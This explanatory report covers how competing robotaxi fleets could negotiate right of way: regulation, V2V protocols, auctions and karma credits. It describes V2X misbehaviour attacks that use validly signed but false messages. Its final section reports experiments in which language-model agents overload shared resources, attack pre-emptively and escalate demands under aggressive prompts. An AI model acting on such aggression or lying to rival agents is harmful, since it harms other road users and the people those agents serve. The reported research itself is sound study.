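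Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how its self-driving cars behave. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a company's cars fall short, regulators can order changes, fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

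The standard could cover some pushy driving, because bad driving can be an offence in British law even when it isn't dangerous. Drivers commit an offence if they inconvenience other road users by driving without reasonable consideration for them. Prosecutors' guidance gives the example of misusing a lane to jump a queue. Under the Act, a self-driving car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. A car that regularly forced its way ahead could therefore be committing infractions, even if it never came close to a crash.

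The same standard can discourage excessive caution. British driving examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation, and a competent driver doesn't wait indefinitely at a junction. But neither part of the standard determines which of two considerate cars should back up on a flat street.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A single 5-second delay is too small to justify an investigation, and a car that goes first in one meeting has done nothing wrong. A regulator would need records from many meetings to see that one company's cars almost always went first.

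### Notices to the company in California

California had the more basic problem that police had nobody to cite when a driverless car broke the law, because the state's traffic code tied citations to a driver, as Wheelfront explained. The Miami Herald gave the illegal U-turn in San Bruno as an example and quoted a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), who said the new rules were meant to close this gap.

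California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the reporting procedure, which took effect on 1 July. An officer who observes an alleged traffic violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving appeared to put others at risk. A manufacturer that misses the deadline could have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

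The notices carry no fine, according to Wheelfront, although repeated or serious violations can put the permit at risk. Parking tickets do carry fines, but these are small enough that a company can treat them as an operating expense. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had incurred nearly $1 million in fines since January 2025, or roughly $120 per ticket. They received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and almost as many in 2026 by 19 July, though the fleet was also busier.

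Restrictions on a permit are much harder for a company to absorb. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The order covered both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and the company then paused freeway rides in every market, including those outside California.

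In one of the incidents, a Waymo was clearly pushy when it tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). The DMV's response affected the whole fleet, so it put far more pressure on the people who choose the fleet's software than a ticket for one car would have.

However, the DMV acted because it considered the cars an imminent hazard to public safety, and an officer can issue a notice only for an alleged violation. A robotaxi may break no law by always going first on a flat, narrow street, or by cutting in just far enough ahead of another car. California's system therefore has no obvious way to penalize a company whose cars are inconsiderate but not dangerous or illegal.

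Federal rules might eventually settle who goes first. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) noted that NHTSA was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for AVs. He argued that manufacturers should have to show what their cars do in exceptional situations, when ordinary driving rules don't give a clear answer.

A meeting between two companies' cars on a flat, narrow street would make a good test of this kind. An examiner could run it a few hundred times, varying which car arrived first. Timing how long the cars took to get through would reveal any deadlocks, and counting how often each yielded would show whether one company's cars were doing all the waiting.

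## What can messages between vehicles add?

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) makes it technically possible for two cars on a flat, narrow street to settle who goes first in well under a second by exchanging a few radio messages. V2V is part of V2X, which also covers messages to and from traffic lights, roadside equipment and pedestrians' phones.

Radio messages can give a car information that its cameras can't detect, such as another car's planned route. But a car loyal to its owner will send whatever helps that owner, so other cars also need a reason to trust its messages.

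### From a position report to an agreement

The simplest V2V message contains the sender's position, speed and direction, and the car broadcasts it up to ten times a second. Americans call it a basic safety message and Europeans call it a cooperative awareness message. The engineering body SAE International sorts these and more advanced exchanges into four classes of cooperation in J3216, first issued in 2020. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025).

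| Class | What the sender communicates | Standards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Where it is and how it is moving | SAE J2735 (basic safety message); ETSI's cooperative awareness message | Published and in use |
| Intent-sharing | What it plans to do | Optional part of SAE J3186 and of ETSI's newer awareness message | Published |
| Agreement-seeking | What it would like others to do | SAE J3186; ETSI's manoeuvre coordination service | SAE published in 2023; ETSI in draft |
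| Prescriptive | What others are to do | SAE J3256 (merging directed from the roadside) | Concept published in 2024 |

SAE International defines the format of the American messages in its *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), also known as J2735. Its negotiating standard, J3186, is *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), which is still in its first edition. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is further behind. It published *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) to prepare for a standard, but a paper from June 2026 still cited a January 2025 draft of the standard itself.

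Sharing status alone would help on the narrow street if the first car to arrive has priority. Cars that exchange their positions and times can work out which arrived first from the same figures, provided they define arrival the same way.

Sharing intent helps more when the other car is about to do something unexpected. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated cars and trucks on a motorway with three lanes each way. A vehicle that wanted to change lanes could ask the one behind the gap to slow down. When vehicles assumed that their neighbours would keep a constant speed, 57 per cent of these lane changes succeeded in light traffic and 41 per cent in denser traffic. When they knew their neighbours' plans, the figures rose to 85 and 79 per cent. The simulation gave each vehicle almost perfect knowledge of what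 the others would do, so these gains depend on the shared plans being accurate and honest.

Two cars with equal claims to a space can share their plans and still get stuck. In the basic scheme that ETSI described, every car broadcasts its planned path, and if two paths conflict, the car with lower priority under traffic law has to change course. If the conflict persists, both cars use a fallback, typically slowing down. On a flat street neither car has lower priority, so both slow down. The shared paths show why they are stuck, but one car still has to ask the other to wait.

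### One negotiated passage

The most detailed public description of such a request comes from Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*. They designed their protocol for lane changes and followed SAE's guidelines. If we move it to the narrow street, where car A would like to go first and car B could wait in a space between parked cars, it works like this:

1. **Intent.** Both cars broadcast their plans at least once a second. A finds that the two plans overlap.
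2. **Request.** A asks B to wait. The message identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and gives the times at which it should start and finish. A repeats it every tenth of a second for up to a second.
3. **Response.** B checks whether it can stop in the space. If it agrees, it sends an acceptance every tenth of a second. If it doesn't, it goes back to broadcasting its ordinary plans, which A takes as a refusal.
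4. **Confirmation.** A confirms and B pulls in.
5. **Execution.** A drives through while both cars keep sending updates. When A is clear, both return to broadcasting their plans, and B sets off.

Either car can start the exchange. ETSI's version also lets B offer to wait before A has asked, and lets the cars make counter-proposals.

Losing a single message hardly matters because the cars repeat everything. If one message in five goes missing at random, the chance of losing all ten requests is about one in ten million. But a parked van could block all ten, and A would then give up after a second and treat B as a car without a radio.

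A lost confirmation is harder to handle. Suppose B accepts A's request, but A's confirmation never reaches B. After one second, B treats the agreement as cancelled and returns to its own plans, while A still treats the right of way as its own. A should detect the change in B's messages, unless those are getting lost too. Adding another round of confirmations doesn't solve the problem, because the sender of the last message can never be sure that it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The cars therefore still need to watch each other. In ETSI's lane-change example, the requesting car moves only after its own sensors confirm that the gap has opened.

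The 2026 protocol also lets either car withdraw from a manoeuvre. A can send a cancellation message every tenth of a second until B acknowledges it by returning to its ordinary messages. B can withdraw by returning to its ordinary messages without receiving a cancellation. In simulated motorway traffic, adding the cancellation message halved the average time vehicles spent in manoeuvres that were going to fail. In medium and heavy traffic, vehicles attempted roughly 20 to 30 per cent more manoeuvres but completed only 5 to 7 per cent more, because many of the extra attempts also ended in cancellation.

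In a lane change, the car behind can easily withdraw by no longer slowing down. But on the narrow street, B can't safely withdraw once A has driven in. A protocol for narrow streets would need a point after which B is committed, and a rule that A backs out if A is the one that can't continue.

The protocol also doesn't explain why B should accept. If a clash means a 401-second delay, B loses 5 seconds by agreeing to wait, but an average of only 4.01 seconds if it refuses and the cars go back to guessing. A car that acts only in its owner's interest would refuse every such request unless it got something in return.

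### Why would a loyal car tell the truth?

Perhaps the cars could just announce what they are going to do, without a formal agreement. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and nobody can check it.

Suppose each car announces "go" or "wait" at the same moment. If only one announces "go", it goes first and the other yields. If both make the same announcement, they have settled nothing and lose 4.01 seconds each on average, as they would without radios. One car's losses in seconds are:

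| | Other announces "go" | Other announces "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| This car announces "go" | 4.01 | 0 |
| This car announces "wait" | 5 | 4.01 |

Each car does better by announcing "go", whatever the other announces, so both announce it every time and the radios save no time. The same happens in any game of chicken on this street, because a car always does better on average by guessing than by giving way for certain.

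The announcement also carries no information about the sender's plans. A car that means to insist wants the other to yield, since it then loses nothing instead of 401 seconds. A car that secretly means to yield also wants the other to yield, since it then loses 4 seconds instead of 5. "I am going" is worth sending in both cases. (Economists contrast this with a message that the sender would want others to believe only if it were true.)

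Giving priority to the first car to announce its move would settle the order, but cars would compete to announce earlier. ETSI gave an example in which two vehicles have an equal right to move into the same gap, and the first to broadcast its intention gets it. A car loyal to its owner would claim every gap it might want as soon as its radio could reach the other cars.

Cheap talk can still help if the cars use it to toss a coin. The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1981 how two people who don't trust each other can do this over the telephone, and cars could use a version of his method:

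- Each car secretly picks 0 or 1 and sends the other a scrambled version, which the other can't read and the sender can't later change.
- Both cars then reveal their numbers and check them against the scrambled versions.
- If the sum is even, A goes first. If it is odd, B does.

Neither car can influence the toss as long as it can't read the other's number in advance. A car that sees it has lost and refuses to reveal its number forfeits. The toss works like a traffic light on a street without one, and it saves the cars just as much time. As with a real light, the cars need a penalty for disobedience if a clash is less bad for them than waiting.

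A coin toss also doesn't account for how much each passenger minds waiting. ETSI considered having cars attach a "cooperation cost" between −1 and 1 to each path they propose. A value of −1 stands for the best path the car could have if everyone else helped it, and 1 for the greatest sacrifice it would make for another car. A car that receives a request can calculate its own cooperation cost for helping and decline if the value is too high.

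This would work well if manufacturers reported their cars' costs honestly. But each manufacturer calculates costs with its own formula, and ETSI noted that two makers' cars would report different costs for the same path. There is no correct figure to compare the reports with, so nobody could prove that a company was inflating its cars' losses.

### What a signature proves

SAE's negotiating protocol relies on a security standard under which a car digitally signs every message and attaches a certificate. The receiver can verify that a device with a valid certificate sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but the content may still be false. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) calls such messages "authenticated-but-wrong".

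Researchers found 16 ways to abuse J3186 and rated eight as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. In one, an attacker makes separate deals with two cars, sending both to the same place at the same time. In another, an attacker uses several identities to pose as vehicles that don't exist. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not carry out the attacks on real cars.

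Monteuuis and colleagues also list a car that refuses every request, which they treat as an attack on the service. But a car that serves only its owner would do the same if the owner gained nothing from waiting. They suggested a detector that flags a car if it declines several requests within about five seconds or repeatedly declines requests from one sender. The second test could catch a company whose cars refuse only a rival's requests, although it might take weeks of records to reveal the pattern.

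Researchers and standards bodies have defined misbehaviour differently. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) used the term for deliberate attacks and treated faulty equipment separately. ETSI (2026) counts any false, misleading or unauthorised information, deliberate or not. The broader definition suits rival fleets better, because a regulator can show that a car reported the wrong position much more easily than it can show why.

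How far detection can go depends on what the car is reporting:

- **Its position and speed.** Other cars can compare these with what their own cameras and radar detect.
- **Its promises.** A car that signs an agreement to wait until a certain time and then drives in has left its partner with signed evidence that it broke the agreement.
- **Its passenger's urgency.** No sensor can check this, and a log can only reveal that a company's passengers are suspiciously often in a hurry.

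When Monteuuis and colleagues were writing, European work on detecting misbehaviour covered position reports and hazard warnings but not manoeuvre messages. ETSI has since published *ITS Misbehaviour Reporting; Interoperability tests specification* (2023), which is used to check that different makers' reporting systems work together.

Cars change their certificates regularly so that nobody can track them, but this also stops a rival from recognising a car that cheated it last week. Robotaxis could give up this privacy more easily than private cars, because they usually carry their company's name on the outside anyway.

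One vehicle that sends false messages can delay many others. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied software sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times traffic lights using cars' position reports. They assumed that an attacker controlled the radio in its own car, so its false reports carried valid signatures. In simulations, false reports from a single car could make traffic 23.4 per cent worse than it would be without the system. In tests modelled on a real intersection, the attack sometimes jammed a whole approach road. During those jams, 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

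That attacker wanted to cause congestion, whereas a car loyal to its owner would only try to get itself a green light. But the experiment shows that a valid signature does little to protect a system that accepts messages without checking whether they are true. An earlier review, *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2017), recommended that cooperation schemes be able to withstand deceptive and misunderstood messages.

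Penalties can deter lying even if most lies go unnoticed. On the narrow street, a lie saves at most 5 seconds. If an audit catches one lie in a thousand, a penalty equivalent to losing more than 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, is enough. Suspending a car from the negotiating system for a few days might be sufficient, provided that being unable to negotiate delays the car by that much in total.

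### Reserving a place at the junction

Most proposals for sharing out road space rely on a computer at the junction, which spares the cars from bargaining with each other. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone introduced the best-known one in 2004. Their system divides the junction into a grid of small tiles and treats it somewhat like a restaurant with tables to book:

1. An approaching car sends the computer its expected arrival time, speed, lane and size, and the direction it wants to go.
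2. The computer simulates the car's path and notes which tiles it would occupy at each moment.
3. If nobody has booked those tiles for those moments, the computer reserves them. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.
4. No car may enter without a reservation.

Dresner and Stone simulated a system in which cars send messages ahead to reserve their passage through an intersection. Measured by delay, it performed 200 to 300 times better than traffic lights and came close to an overpass, where no car waits for cross traffic. Cars from different directions can cross within a moment of each other, and none has to wait at a red light when the road is empty.

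Results for whole road networks are more mixed. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016), in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, found large improvements in a model of downtown Austin but also constructed two realistic networks where reservations did worse than traffic lights. Serving cars in the order their requests arrive can favour side streets over busy main roads and attract drivers to routes that make congestion worse.

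Reservations stop cars from competing for space inside the junction, since a car without a reservation has to wait. However, first come, first served rewards early requests, so an owner could have its car book a slot before knowing whether the car will need it. The computer can limit this by allowing each car one reservation and penalising cars that don't turn up. It still can't let a car carrying a passenger on an urgent trip go ahead of an empty one.

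### Paying to go first

An auction can take urgency into account. Suppose the passenger in car A would pay 20 cents to avoid a 5-second wait, and the passenger in car B would pay 3 cents. Each car bids that amount, and the higher bidder goes first and pays the lower bid, so A goes first and pays 3 cents.

Under this rule, a car does best to bid exactly what going first is worth to its passenger. Suppose that is 20 cents for car A. If A bids only 10, it saves nothing when it wins, because B's bid sets the price, and it loses if B bids 15, a price worth paying. If A bids 30 and B bids 25, A wins but pays 25 cents for something worth 20. A car can therefore no longer claim to be in a hurry without risking a payment.

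The money should go to a third party such as the city. If it went to the car that waited, B would have a reason to bid 19 cents, hoping to lose and collect that amount.

Vasirani and Ossowski (2012) added auctions to Dresner and Stone's system in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*. Drivers who bid more got through faster, but average delay was higher than under first come, first served. Average delay weights all drivers' time equally, so it can rise even when the time saved is worth more to the drivers who save it than the time lost is to the others.

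The more serious objection is that auctions favour the rich. A wealthy passenger in no hurry might pay 50 cents to avoid a short wait, while a nurse who is late for a shift can afford only 10. The auction sends the wealthy passenger first, because a bid reflects both the urgency of the trip and the bidder's wealth. Carlino, Boyles and Stone (2013), in *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, tried to reduce this problem by having the system bid on behalf of drivers with small budgets, so that their trips wouldn't take unreasonably long.

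A robotaxi company that gains from delaying its rivals' cars might also bid more than its own passengers' time is worth. The company with the most cash could do this the longest.

### Earning the right to hurry

Karma schemes replace money with credits that nobody can buy. A car earns credits by giving way and spends them to go first. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) proposed this for junctions in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*.

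In a simple version for the narrow street, every car starts with a few credits and can bid one or none in each meeting. The higher bidder goes first, and a coin toss decides ties. If the winner bid a credit, that credit goes to the car that waits.

Suppose one trip in five is urgent, and a 5-second wait counts as 5 points of harm on an ordinary trip and 50 on an urgent one. If car A is on an urgent trip and meets car B on an ordinary one, A bids a credit, goes first and gives the credit to B. B's wait causes 5 points of harm, whereas A's would have caused 50. When B has an urgent trip next week, it can use that credit with any car it meets, even if it never meets A again.

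If the cars always tossed a coin, each would suffer an average of 7 points per meeting. If they all bid a credit only on urgent trips and never ran out, the average would fall to 3.4:

- On an urgent trip, a car waits only if the other trip is also urgent and it loses the toss. This happens on 10 per cent of urgent trips and adds 1 point to the overall average.
- On an ordinary trip, it waits whenever the other trip is urgent and half the time when it isn't. This happens on 60 per cent of ordinary trips and adds 2.4 points.

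The true average would be somewhat higher because a car can run out of credits after several urgent trips in a row.

Suppose one owner's car always bids a credit when it has one. It goes first in nine meetings out of ten while its credits last, but it spends them much faster than it earns them. In the long run it has no credits about 80 per cent of the time, including on most of its urgent trips. Its average is 7 points, the same as under a coin toss and about twice the honest cars' average. The scheme doesn't need to check whether a passenger is really in a hurry, because an owner that exaggerates on ordinary trips usually has no credits left for urgent ones.

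Owners in real schemes could choose among many bids and would adjust them to their balances. Censi and colleagues calculated how self-interested agents would behave in equilibrium and found that the total benefit came very close to what a central planner could achieve. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2023) studied a more general version in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* and found that karma could be both efficient and fair over time if agents cared enough about the future. An agent that thinks only about today's trip has no reason to save credits. The scheme worked less evenly when agents had different needs, and Elokda and colleagues suggested redistributing some karma.

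People also seem able to use karma. In *Karma: An Experimental Study* (2024), Elokda, Nax and colleagues had volunteers compete online for a resource that they sometimes needed urgently. The group was better off with karma than with random allocation, even though nobody had practised beforehand. Karma worked best when urgent needs were rare but serious and when participants had only two bids to choose from.

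Karma treats rich and poor passengers alike only if credits can't be exchanged for money, and a robotaxi company could get around this. Its empty cars lose little by waiting, so they could earn credits all day, and the company could spend those credits on passengers who pay for a faster ride. It makes sense for empty cars to let others go first, but the company might also send them into narrow streets just to collect credits, causing the conflicts that the scheme is supposed to settle. It could also register fake cars to claim their starting credits. The scheme's operator would have to tie accounts to verified vehicles and perhaps give no credits to cars without passengers. It would also have to take credits away from cars that lose the bidding but drive in anyway.

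### Who has the radios?

As of late 2026, there is no public sign that rival robotaxi fleets negotiate with each other by radio. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) blamed the Austin standoff on the lack of such negotiation.

The United States has set aside radio frequencies for traffic messages but doesn't require cars to use them. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission cut the band from 75 to 30 megahertz, gave the rest to uses such as Wi-Fi, and chose a cellular technology (C-V2X) over an older one based on Wi-Fi. It adopted final rules in November 2024. One of the 10-megahertz channels is for public uses such as tolls and convoys, according to *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026). NHTSA proposed in 2017 that every new car carry V2V equipment, but formally withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Department of Transportation's 2024 plan relies on voluntary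 deployment and aims to cover a fifth of the country's main highways by 2028 and all of them by 2036. The planned equipment is mostly roadside, so it would do little for two cars on a side street.

Europe has more cars with radios. Volkswagen made Wi-Fi-based ones standard in the Golf it launched in 2019. The same year, EU member states rejected a regulation that would have favoured that technology, and the rules now allow either. Cars with different types of radio can't exchange messages directly. The radios now on the road mainly broadcast positions and hazard warnings, so cars can't use them to negotiate a passage. The European Commission has reported that EU funding is helping to equip long stretches of road with compatible systems, but that most member states still have a lot to do to make the required traffic data available.

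China reserved 20 megahertz for cellular V2X in 2018 and chose 20 cities and groups of cities in 2024 for trials that connect vehicles, roads and cloud computers. It also has its own standard for coordinating manoeuvres, as Monteuuis and colleagues noted, and the Chinese, American and European specifications differ. A company that operates on several continents might have to support all three.

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications on vehicles that share information and plan together. It finds that researchers still test these vehicles mostly in simulations, on prepared data and offline, rather than on real roads.

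Robotaxi companies have had little reason to hurry to install radios for negotiating with other vehicles. A radio is of no use for negotiating until other cars have one too, and a robotaxi has to drive safely among cars and pedestrians without one. SAE International explicitly avoids suggesting that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Without cooperation, the companies mostly lose time, and the encounters where it could help are still a small share of the total.

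Two fleets could start exchanging messages without special radios. Robotaxis already have mobile data connections, so their companies' computers could send requests and acceptances over the internet. This would be slower than direct radio, but a half-second delay is acceptable when two cars have already stopped. The companies would need to agree on a message format, a way to identify the cars and a random way to break ties. Any two of the three companies in Austin could try this without waiting for the third, a regulator or the owners of private cars.

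## Do language-model agents escalate when their owners compete?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose its actions. Its owner controls it mainly through written instructions, called a prompt. People already use such agents to book appointments, buy things and write software, so two agents with different owners can compete for the same appointment, much as two robotaxis can compete for the same gap in traffic.

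An experiment can show escalation only if the agents act more than once, can see what the others did, and become more aggressive in response. Agents can fail to coordinate without any of these conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, and adds collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders.

### Too many requests for too few places

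In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents share a resource that could serve only one or two of them at a time. In each round, every agent either requested a place or stayed away. An agent gained a point for requesting a place when there were enough for everyone who asked, or for staying away when too many others asked. Otherwise it lost a point. The prompt gave the number of agents and places and told each agent to score as much as possible. Some agents also received a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. The agents saw how many requests there had been in the last five to ten rounds but could not exchange messages.

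There were 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each. The larger models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

Mori and Johnson calculated a baseline for how often agents would overload the resource if they requested places at random, with average demand equal to the number of places. With four agents and two places, each agent would request a place half the time, and three or more would request one at the same time in 31 per cent of rounds (5 in 16). With three agents and one place, the baseline is 26 per cent. In the actual runs with four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent.

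The random baseline is a sensible target for an engineer who wants to avoid overload, but agents that care only about their own scores would cause overload more often. If two of the other three agents request a place, the fourth loses a point whatever it does, so it has no reason not to request one too. In the equilibrium where all four use the same strategy, each requests a place about 65 per cent of the time, and overload occurs in 57 per cent of rounds. Compared with that equilibrium, the smaller models behaved much as self-interested players would, and only the larger ones requested places too often.

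Mori and Johnson cautioned that the runs differed in the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness, as well as in model size. These other differences may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models.

The 72.5 per cent overload rate is hard to reconcile with another of Mori and Johnson's results. An overload takes requests from at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson placed 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a group whose members contributed to an overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average.

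The overload rates are averages over whole runs, so even if they are right, they don't show whether demands escalated. A group that asked too often from the start would look the same as one whose demands grew.

### Do agents that think alike get in each other's way?

Mori and Johnson attribute this to the agents reasoning in similar ways. After two quiet rounds, for example, an agent might infer that the next will be quiet too and request a place. That inference would be good if only one agent made it, but if the others draw it from the same history, they all ask at once and overload the resource. After seeing the crowded round, they all stay away and leave the places empty.

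The effect on total demand depends on how closely the agents' choices are correlated:

variance of the number of requests = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of agents, p is the chance that each requests a place, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With four agents that each ask half the time, the variance in the number of requests is 1 if they choose independently and 2.5 if ρ is 0.5, so correlated demand swings further from its average of two requests. If all four always make the same choice, overload occurs in half of all rounds, compared with 31 per cent when they choose independently.

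But synchronisation can't fully explain the result for the larger models. An overload takes at least three requests, so if demand averages two requests per round, overloads can occur in at most two thirds of rounds, however the agents time their requests. Overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds, so the agents must also have asked too often on average.

In groups where every agent had the same personality, Mori and Johnson found little correlation between individual choices. Three optimistic agents competing for one place still overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds. The figure was 81 per cent for agents told that patterns repeat, 70 per cent for contrarians and 25 per cent for cautious agents. Three agents that each independently asked for the place 80 per cent of the time would overload it in about 90 per cent of rounds. So similar reasoning probably did more harm by making all the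 agents ask too often than by making them ask at the same time.

Randomising when each agent asks breaks up synchronised requests, but doesn't help if every agent asks too often. Mori and Johnson suggested that the language model should set only the probability of a request and leave each decision to chance. This would deal with both problems if the probability were low enough.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reported a related finding for seven much smaller models, which competed for one to six places without knowing how many were available. The models included GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model a company would now use as an agent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also treats overuse of a shared supply as a coordination failure. It cites an earlier experiment, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve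 a renewable resource.

Similarity can also make agents less aggressive. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. An agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice has a reason to yield, because it expects that if it insists, its opponent will too. However, two such cars on the narrow street would both yield, so they would still need a convention for which car goes first.

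### Attacking before the other side can

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when attacking first gives an advantage. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The prompt ranked the results as in a prisoner's dilemma, where the worst result for an agent was to do nothing while the other attacked. Games could last up to ten periods, but the agents were told only that the number was unknown.

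Chupilkin ran this baseline and three variations 20 times each with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, or 320 games in total.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in conflict | Conflicts that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents instead of two | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Agents know there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
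| Agents can send public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Agents in this experiment attacked often but almost never escalated. In the baseline, only one of the 29 pairs that avoided an attack in the first period fought later. Victims could not retaliate, because an attack ended the game before they could respond. When agents attacked, they often did so as a precaution. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff".

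Across all four versions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in conflict, compared with 32.5 per cent of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline. An owner could therefore make an agent much more or less aggressive by choosing a different model, without changing the prompt.

When the agents knew that the tenth period was the last, even Sonnet's games all ended in conflict. The agents could reason backwards from the end. Neither has a future to protect in the tenth period, so both should attack then. Holding back in the ninth period therefore protects nothing, so both should attack then too, and so on back to the first. Rival robotaxi fleets have no fixed end date unless a company is about to leave a city.

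Sonnet had no conflicts in its baseline games but had them in 30 per cent of its three-agent games. Adding a third agent could make conflict more common even if each agent were no more aggressive than before, because one more agent might attack, but the extra agent evidently changed Sonnet's behaviour too.

Agents could read one another's messages only in later periods, but nearly all the conflicts began in the first. The fall in conflict from 65 to 42.5 per cent therefore happened almost entirely before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the prospect of communicating made restraint seem more worthwhile, or the mention of a public channel made the game seem more cooperative. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents can talk each other out of a conflict.

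### When demands do rise

The clearest evidence of escalation comes from agents that bargained over a road. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent negotiated for all the self-driving cars on a road and another for all the human drivers. Both agents used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google.

The agents had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide the road's width. In each round, both publicly claimed a share and sent a message. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, each side got the share it claimed. Otherwise they tried again, and each extra round reduced the value of the final shares by 10 per cent. If all five rounds failed, the road was split in proportion to each side's traffic.

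Of 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement and 330 broke down. In one breakdown, the two agents' claims added up to 1.05 times the width of the road in the first round, then 1.13, 1.15, 1.30 and 1.42. Their messages grew more hostile as the claims rose, and ended in a threat. Zhou and colleagues counted a negotiation as escalating if one agent pressured or dismissed the other and the other responded by raising its claim. This happened at least once in every breakdown, but in only 2.7 per cent of agreements.

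Part of that contrast comes from how escalation was measured. An agent can't raise its claim until the second round, and many successful negotiations had ended by then. The measure also includes cases in which only one side became more demanding. In another failed negotiation, the AVs' agent gradually reduced its claim from 0.85 to 0.65 while the human drivers' agent raised its claim from 0.30 to 0.50, so the total stayed at 1.15 throughout. The drivers' agent was taking advantage of the other's retreat, so this wasn't escalation by both sides.

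Successful and failed negotiations differed less in how harshly the agents spoke than in how they changed their claims. When pressed to concede, agents pushed back verbally about as often in successful negotiations as in failed ones. But they lowered their claims 52 per cent of the time in successful negotiations, and raised them 67 per cent of the time in failed ones. Zhou and colleagues described these patterns but did not claim that escalation caused the breakdowns.

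### What the owner asks for

Each agent's prompt described it as either aggressive or fair. An aggressive agent had to get as much of the road as possible, even at the other side's expense, while a fair agent had to seek a division fair to both. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) compared how often each combination of aggressive and fair agents reached agreement, in what appear to be the same 1,080 negotiations. In half the negotiations, both agents also received some facts about traffic, such as the larger safety gaps that human drivers need.

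| Instructions | Agreement with traffic facts | Agreement without them |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% | 30% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 55% | 70% |
| Only the AVs' agent fair | 84% | 86% |
| Both fair | 99% | 100% |

All but one of the 330 breakdowns therefore involved at least one agent with aggressive instructions. This is strong evidence that an owner's instructions can produce escalation, at least with this model. Since no agent had neutral instructions, we can't tell how the model would bargain if its owner didn't mention temperament.

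The aggressive agents often did badly for their own side. When both sides had equal traffic, a breakdown in negotiations gave each half the road, but the delay made that half worth only about as much as 33 per cent of the road in the first round. An agent would have done better to accept 34 per cent then. But in the version with traffic facts, only one of 15 negotiations between aggressive agents with equal traffic ended in agreement, compared with 35 per cent when traffic was unequal. Unequal traffic may have given the agents an obvious basis for dividing the road, as a slope does for two cars that meet on a hill.

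Facts about traffic made the fair agent representing human drivers less accommodating, because it could now argue that its drivers needed more space for safety. The agreement rate fell from 70 to 55 per cent. Agents that explain their needs to each other may therefore just find better reasons not to give way.

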